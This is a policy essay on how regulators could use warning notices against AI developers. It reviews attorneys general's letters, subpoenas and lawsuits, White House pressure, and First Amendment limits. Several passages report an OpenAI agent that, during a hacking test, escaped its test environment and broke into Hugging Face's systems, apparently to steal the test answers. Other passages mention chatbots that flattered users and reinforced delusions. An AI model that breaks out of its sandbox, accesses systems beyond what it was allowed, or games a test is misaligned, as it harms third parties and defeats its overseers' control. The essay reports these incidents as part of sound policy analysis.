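Publishing a notice puts pressure on the developer and lets other companies see how the regulator interprets the law, but it can also help attackers. A notice that explained exactly how to get past Pellam's bioweapons filter would be dangerous until Pellam had fixed the filter, and perhaps afterwards if other companies' filters had the same weakness.

SB 53 lets developers redact their own documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. A regulator could follow the same rule for warning notices, publishing the legal provision, the alleged violation and the deadline, and putting the technical details in a confidential annex. Almost everything in the notice to OpenAI would have been public anyway. Developers will be tempted to call embarrassing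 facts trade secrets, so the regulator should decide what to redact after hearing the company's request.

The regulator also has to protect its sources. SB 53 exempts incident reports and employees' reports from California's public records law. If a notice to Pellam quoted the former employee, Pellam could probably work out who it was, and the next employee might keep quiet. The regulator could avoid this by asking Pellam for its test records and citing those.

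The FDA often posts a warning letter before readers can see any reply. An AI regulator could instead publish the notice on the day the reply is due and post the reply with it. That would be fairer to a company like OpenAI with a serious argument to make, but it would give up about three weeks of public pressure. The regulator should publish at once if customers need the warning to protect themselves.

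### When to skip the notice

A regulator should go to court or use its emergency powers, if it has any, without sending a notice first when serious harm could happen while it waits for a reply. Examples are a planned release of dangerous weights that the developer won't postpone and a model that is attacking other companies' computers. A notice is also a poor choice if the developer might use the time to destroy records, or if one of the FDA's exceptions applies, such as when the developer has lied to the government or already received a notice about similar conduct. If the developer has finished an irreversible act, there may be nothing left to correct, and the regulator can just decide whether to seek a penalty.

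A warning notice would have been much more useful in response to the February dispute than after the Hugging Face attack, when it would have added little. In the February dispute, the wording was unclear, nobody had reported any harm, and OpenAI held the evidence that mattered. In a notice on 2 March, the state would have asked how the company knew its model couldn't act alone for long periods, with an answer due more than three months before the attack. After the attack, OpenAI knew what had happened, and the state needed records that the company apparently didn't want to hand over.

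## Warning letters and informal requests already sent to AI developers

State attorneys general have been writing to AI developers since at least August 2025. In their letters, they tend to ask for more than the FDA does in a warning letter and explain less. They sometimes demand broad changes from a dozen companies at once, and they rarely specify what would satisfy them. Several companies made changes around the time of a letter, but they were usually also facing lawsuits or bad publicity, or needed the same officials' consent for a deal.

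### Two letters about chatbots

In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children. *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states*, from the Louisiana Attorney General's Office, describes internal Meta documents that allowed the company's chatbots to flirt and act out romances with children as young as eight. According to the letter, other companies' chatbots had allegedly encouraged teenagers towards suicide and murder. The attorneys general warned the companies to stop but set no date for a reply.

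A letter to twelve companies can't easily describe what each did wrong. Meta's rules were damning evidence against Meta, but Apple and Perplexity couldn't tell from them what to correct.

On 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general sent a more specific letter to thirteen companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *42 Attorneys General sent letter to artificial intelligence companies*. It concerned answers that flatter users, feed their anger or reinforce their delusions. The new recipient was Character Technologies, which ran the companion chatbot Character.AI. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), states already require companies to warn users of risks and not to market defective products, and the attorneys general considered these answers "dark patterns", or designs that manipulate people.

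The attorneys general listed many safeguards they wanted. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Warning Letter from 42 State Attorneys General* (2025) quotes their request that each company "confirm to us your commitment" by 16 January 2026. They also asked for meetings, Inside Investigator reported. The companies had 38 days, longer than the FDA's usual three weeks, but the deadline was only for promising the changes. A company could meet it by email without showing the attorneys general whether its chatbot behaved any differently.

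States then began suing. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) called Kentucky's case against Character Technologies the first state action against an AI chatbot, and reported that some companies had already begun changing their policies to prepare for investigations. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

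Eleven days later, a coalition of 42 attorneys general led by New York's Letitia James served OpenAI with a subpoena, a binding demand for documents. The subpoena's subjects included advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and the flattery criticized in the December letter (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI responded by highlighting its measures for children.

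On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violent attacks. The states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the models can be shown to be aligned with human values, Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that its protections for young users were better than most. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards and parental controls.

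The October lawsuits make a warning letter more threatening than SB 53 alone would. States had already won $942 million from Meta with similar consumer-protection claims, while California's maximum fine for a first breach of a safety framework is $1 million. A developer that ignores a letter about harmed or misled customers could therefore lose a lot of money. Pellam faces less risk, since its skipped tests have not hurt any customer that we know of. But a state could bring this kind of claim if Pellam had advertised its model as tested by outsiders.

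### California's letter to xAI

On 16 January 2026, the day the December commitments were due, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. Such a letter demands that the recipient stop conduct the sender considers illegal but, unlike a court order, doesn't bind the recipient. xAI's chatbot Grok had been producing sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. Bonta had opened an investigation two days earlier. He relied on California's laws against non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material, and gave xAI five days to show that it was dealing with the problem.

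Bonta's letter to xAI was much closer to a good warning notice than the multistate letters were. It addressed one company about one kind of output, cited specific laws and set a short deadline. xAI could also comply fairly easily, because it only had to block certain image requests and could leave the rest of Grok running.

However, the best-known change came before the letter. On 14 January, the social network X, where many people use Grok, announced that the chatbot would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes. As Fortune noted, European regulators were also investigating Grok over sexualised images, so even a change made after the letter would have had several possible causes.

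### The letter to OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach

The fifteen attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI on 3 August 2026 made a more difficult request. Their letter followed a July test of an AI agent's hacking ability, which OpenAI ran with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agent escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI worked out that its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

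Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led the coalition, and the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) addressed the letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It asked OpenAI to do three things:

- keep all records in eleven categories, ranging from the intrusion itself to employees' complaints about testing
- make sure that nobody at the company suffered for reporting unlawful or harmful activities
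- "immediately cease and desist" from internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced, complex hacks.

The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI might have broken state and federal laws, such as those on consumer protection and data privacy, but did not cite specific sections. It isn't obvious how an internal test that goes wrong deceives consumers. The states could perhaps argue that OpenAI had misled its customers about how carefully it works.

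Ignoring the request to keep records could have led to a penalty, though refusing to stop the tests carried none of its own. The attorneys general warned that courts could impose sanctions for lost evidence if someone later sued, and the letter made it hard for OpenAI to claim that it hadn't expected a lawsuit.

The attorneys general set no date for a reply. They wanted the tests to stop until OpenAI proved that it could run them in a "controlled and responsible way", but did not say what evidence would be enough or who would judge it. One state might accept a test environment with no internet connection while another might insist on an outside audit, so OpenAI would have had to guess what was required or ask each of the fifteen offices.

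OpenAI also had a good reason not to comply in full. Hacking tests are one of the main ways a developer learns that a model is dangerous and needs more safeguards. If OpenAI had stopped them all, both it and regulators would have known less about its next model. The attorneys general could have asked OpenAI to suspend the tests only until it had cut the internet connection and assigned someone to watch the agent. OpenAI could have taken both steps within days, and an outside expert could have checked them.

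In *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026), Bird accused the company of playing down the breach and being vague in public. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reported that all fifteen signers were Republicans and that they did not announce a lawsuit. Republican attorneys general had already written to Altman in May to demand answers about OpenAI's nonprofit status.

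### From a letter to subpoenas

Alabama, one of the fifteen states, made part of the request binding. On 20 August, 17 days after the letter, its Attorney General's Office signed *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026). The subpoena cites a section of the state's deceptive trade practices law, makes sixteen requests and orders OpenAI to respond by 10 a.m. on 14 September. Many of the requests closely follow the letter, but the subpoena requires OpenAI to hand over the records instead of just keeping them, and someone at the company must swear that the response is complete. It doesn't order OpenAI to stop any tests.

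Alabama also asked OpenAI to name every employee who had raised a concern about the safety of model testing, presumably so the state could interview them. But employees who had complained in confidence might not have wanted their employer to compile such a list, and the August letter had asked OpenAI to protect people like them.

Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall announced the investigation as a follow-up to the August letter (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Two days after the deadline, his chief counsel, Katherine Robertson, said in a television interview that Alabama "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought". She wanted to know what had happened, why, and how OpenAI intended to fix it before deciding whether to take further legal action (Knowles, *Katherine Robertson*, 2026).

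A warning notice should include those questions, and the fifteen attorneys general could have sent them to OpenAI on 3 August with a deadline. OpenAI might have answered no more fully than it answered the subpoena, but the states would have learned that weeks earlier. Robertson argued that attorneys general have "a lot more agile" tools than Congress, and she has a point about speed. She was also the Republican nominee to succeed Marshall, so she had a reason to be seen confronting a large technology company.

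Other investigations followed. Bonta said when announcing California's subpoena that developers have "a moral and legal responsibility" to ensure their models don't carry out or enable cyberattacks, including during testing (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The Federal Trade Commission was reportedly about to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. Delaware had also served a subpoena by early November (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

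Six of the eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October had signed the August letter, so they went to court within 72 days of it. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) shows that the hacking was among their complaints, although the suits were largely about how ChatGPT treats its users. Few FDA warning letters lead to court, so these states acted on their threat unusually quickly by comparison.

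In mid-August, OpenAI announced that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story. By 30 September it had also sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models, Duball reports. Neither step met the fifteen states' request that OpenAI stop one kind of test.

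### California and Delaware's power over OpenAI's restructuring

In September 2025, Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, wrote to OpenAI's board about deaths linked to ChatGPT. They asked about safety measures and reminded the board that they were reviewing the company's planned restructuring. The senders of the other letters were not conducting a comparable review.

OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit, and under its original restructuring plan the nonprofit would have stopped overseeing the for-profit business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the intended beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. She opened her review in October 2024. California was also investigating by January 2025, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025).

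Later in September, Bonta told Bloomberg that he was "encouraged" by a conversation with Altman. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) adds that he was also encouraged by steps OpenAI had taken after a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide.

On 28 October 2025, Jennings announced that she would not object to the restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments she had secured as a condition. Several of them concern safety:

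- The nonprofit keeps control of the new company and can appoint and remove its directors.
- On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's.
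- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about significant changes in how it is governed.

California obtained a separate memorandum of understanding, according to State AG Report.

OpenAI probably made most of these commitments because officials had the power to object to the deal. Jennings made them a condition of her decision, and OpenAI had already dropped its plan to remove the nonprofit's control after she and Bonta pressed it to do so. No multistate letter is known to have produced anything comparable. The September letter contributed much less, since Delaware's review was already eleven months old when the two officials sent it. Some commitments also preserved what OpenAI already had. For example, the safety committee existed before the deal and kept its chair.

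This was a power over a corporate deal, not a licence to train or release a model. So officials can have strong leverage over a developer without a licensing regime if the developer needs something else from them. Pellam would need their consent for anything similar only if it had also started as a charity.

A power like this also works only once. After Jennings consented, she had no approval left to withhold, and a year later her department had to use a subpoena to investigate the Hugging Face breach. The commitments had not prevented the breach. OpenAI's safety committee oversees model development as well as releases, but its power to halt a release did little to guard against an accident in an internal test.

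### Why a change after a letter proves little

The main changes that followed letters may have had other causes. The table lists a plausible one for each change.

| Change | Letter it might be credited to | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's steps to protect young users, September 2025 | The August letter from 44 attorneys general, or the letter to OpenAI's board | A lawsuit over a teenager's suicide |
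| OpenAI's commitments on safety and governance, October 2025 | The letter to OpenAI's board | OpenAI wanted two states not to object to its restructuring |
| Limits on Grok's images, January 2026 | California's letter to xAI | X announced them two days before the letter |
| OpenAI's slower model development, August 2026 | The letter from fifteen attorneys general | The breach itself, and a planned stock market listing |

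Officials tend to send letters at the height of a scandal, when a company also has the most other reasons to change. We would therefore expect improvements to follow many of the letters even if the letters had no effect.

It is also hard to find companies to compare the recipients with, because the two chatbot letters left out few large developers. Character Technologies is a possible comparison for the months between the letters, since it received the December letter but was not among the twelve companies the Louisiana announcement lists for August. However, families were suing it at the time, so its behaviour would tell us little about the effect of letters.

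The letters could also have done more good than the table suggests, because nobody would record it as compliance if a company changed its policies because it saw a rival receive a letter. Bloomberg Government's report that companies were preparing for investigations is consistent with this, although they may have been reacting to Kentucky's lawsuit.

Better evidence would come from the companies' internal records, which could show whether OpenAI's managers decided to slow development before or after the letter of 3 August. If they decided afterwards, with the letter attached to the minutes, the letter probably contributed. The states' subpoenas may already cover such records, since Alabama asked for all documents relating to the breach. Regulators could also learn more by asking for specific changes. If a notice lists ten safeguards and companies adopt them much faster than similar ones it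 doesn't mention, the notice is more likely to be the cause.

### Requests from the White House and a summons in Shanghai

The public can read these letters, but the reasons for an informal request may not be public. In summer 2026, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6, reportedly because the White House had asked it to. After the Fable shutdown, OpenAI had a strong reason to agree to the request. *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that nobody knew what had made the model too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough.

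The request apparently worked, at least in that OpenAI waited. But outsiders have almost no way to judge whether it made anyone safer. Unlike with a published warning notice, there was no public statement of the legal provision or the suspected violation, and no agreed point at which the matter was closed.

Around the end of September, OpenAI and other companies also reached a public agreement with the White House, committing to more internal oversight and independent audits under a nonbinding framework. Duball cites reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had circulated a draft before the companies met President Trump. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, admitted that the companies would have to make the commitments more specific. Until they do, a regulator would struggle to base a warning notice on the commitments, since it couldn't point to exactly what a company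 had failed to do.

Chinese regulators often summon a company's managers to a meeting, tell them what is wrong and announce the meeting publicly. In June 2025, Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, an app where people chat with AI characters, over sexually suggestive conversations that could harm minors. It told the company to correct the problem at once.

A Chinese summons resembles a warning notice, but it is backed by rules that in practice work much like a licence for chatbots. Since August 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The Zhumengdao case therefore provides little evidence about whether a notice can work without licensing.

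### The objection that informal pressure is hidden licensing

Londoño argues that the Trump administration has created "a licensing system in disguise". According to President Trump's executive order, its voluntary tests were not a licensing regime. The government then used export controls against Anthropic, which nobody in the industry had expected. Londoño concludes that the tests aren't really voluntary, because companies that skip them can now expect retaliation.

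He also thinks this is worse than an FDA for AI, which he opposes. A formal regulator has to base its decisions on technical grounds and specific risks, publish its reasons, and let companies appeal. Congress can also oversee it. Anthropic instead had to negotiate in private.

Londoño's argument is strong as a criticism of the White House, but it rests mainly on one shutdown and one delay. OpenAI may have agreed to the delay partly because it also wanted to avoid releasing a dangerous model. The argument applies much less to the state letters, which companies could mostly ignore until a state went to court, where a judge would hear their side. A request starts to work like a licence when the company has to satisfy the official before it can sell its product, and California's attorney general doesn't have that power over Pellam.

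The US Supreme Court set a limit on informal pressure in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which now houses the state's AI office. After a school shooting in 2018, she published letters urging banks and insurers to consider the reputational risks of doing business with the NRA, a gun-rights group. According to the NRA, she also privately told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.

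The Court held unanimously that the NRA had a valid claim under the First Amendment if these allegations were true. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not use threats of enforcement to punish or suppress its speech. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts look at the official's words and tone, what power the official has, whether the recipient understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences for refusing. In 2025, however, an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the suit because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

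*Vullo* wouldn't stop a regulator from writing to Pellam about skipped tests, because the regulator would be threatening to enforce a valid law, not to punish Pellam for anything it has said. The attorneys general took a greater risk in December, when they asked companies to change what their chatbots tell people. American courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers count as protected speech. If the answers are protected, a state would have to show that it was enforcing a legitimate consumer law and not suppressing answers it disliked.

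The case also suggests that anyone drafting a notice should threaten only the penalties for the violation it addresses. The most damaging allegation against Vullo was that she had offered to overlook unrelated violations. An attorney general writing to Pellam about its safety tests therefore shouldn't hint at what might happen to a separate investigation of its advertising.

The best reply to Londoño's objection is that officials are much easier to hold to account for a written, published notice than for a private request. Journalists and lawyers could see from the August 2026 letter that the fifteen states had cited no particular section of law. OpenAI could have answered in public, point by point. If Pellam gets a phone call asking it to delay a model, it may not know whether the caller speaks for the government.

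A written threat can still be unlawful. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors written notices listing titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not punish anyone, but its notices mentioned prosecution, and police officers visited a distributor to ask how he had responded. He stopped selling the books. Because the notices were in writing, the publishers could use them as evidence in court.

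Publication can also harm the company, since an unfair accusation can do damage before anyone reads the answer. A company usually can't get a court to review a non-final notice, so its only way to dispute one may be to write back to the same official. A published notice improves on a private request only if the regulator cites the law it relies on, publishes the company's reply and explains what would close the matter.

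Congress could require that when federal officials ask a developer to delay or withdraw a model, they put the request in writing within a few days and publish it once any security details are safe to release. Officials who can get a developer to agree by phone are unlikely to do this voluntarily.
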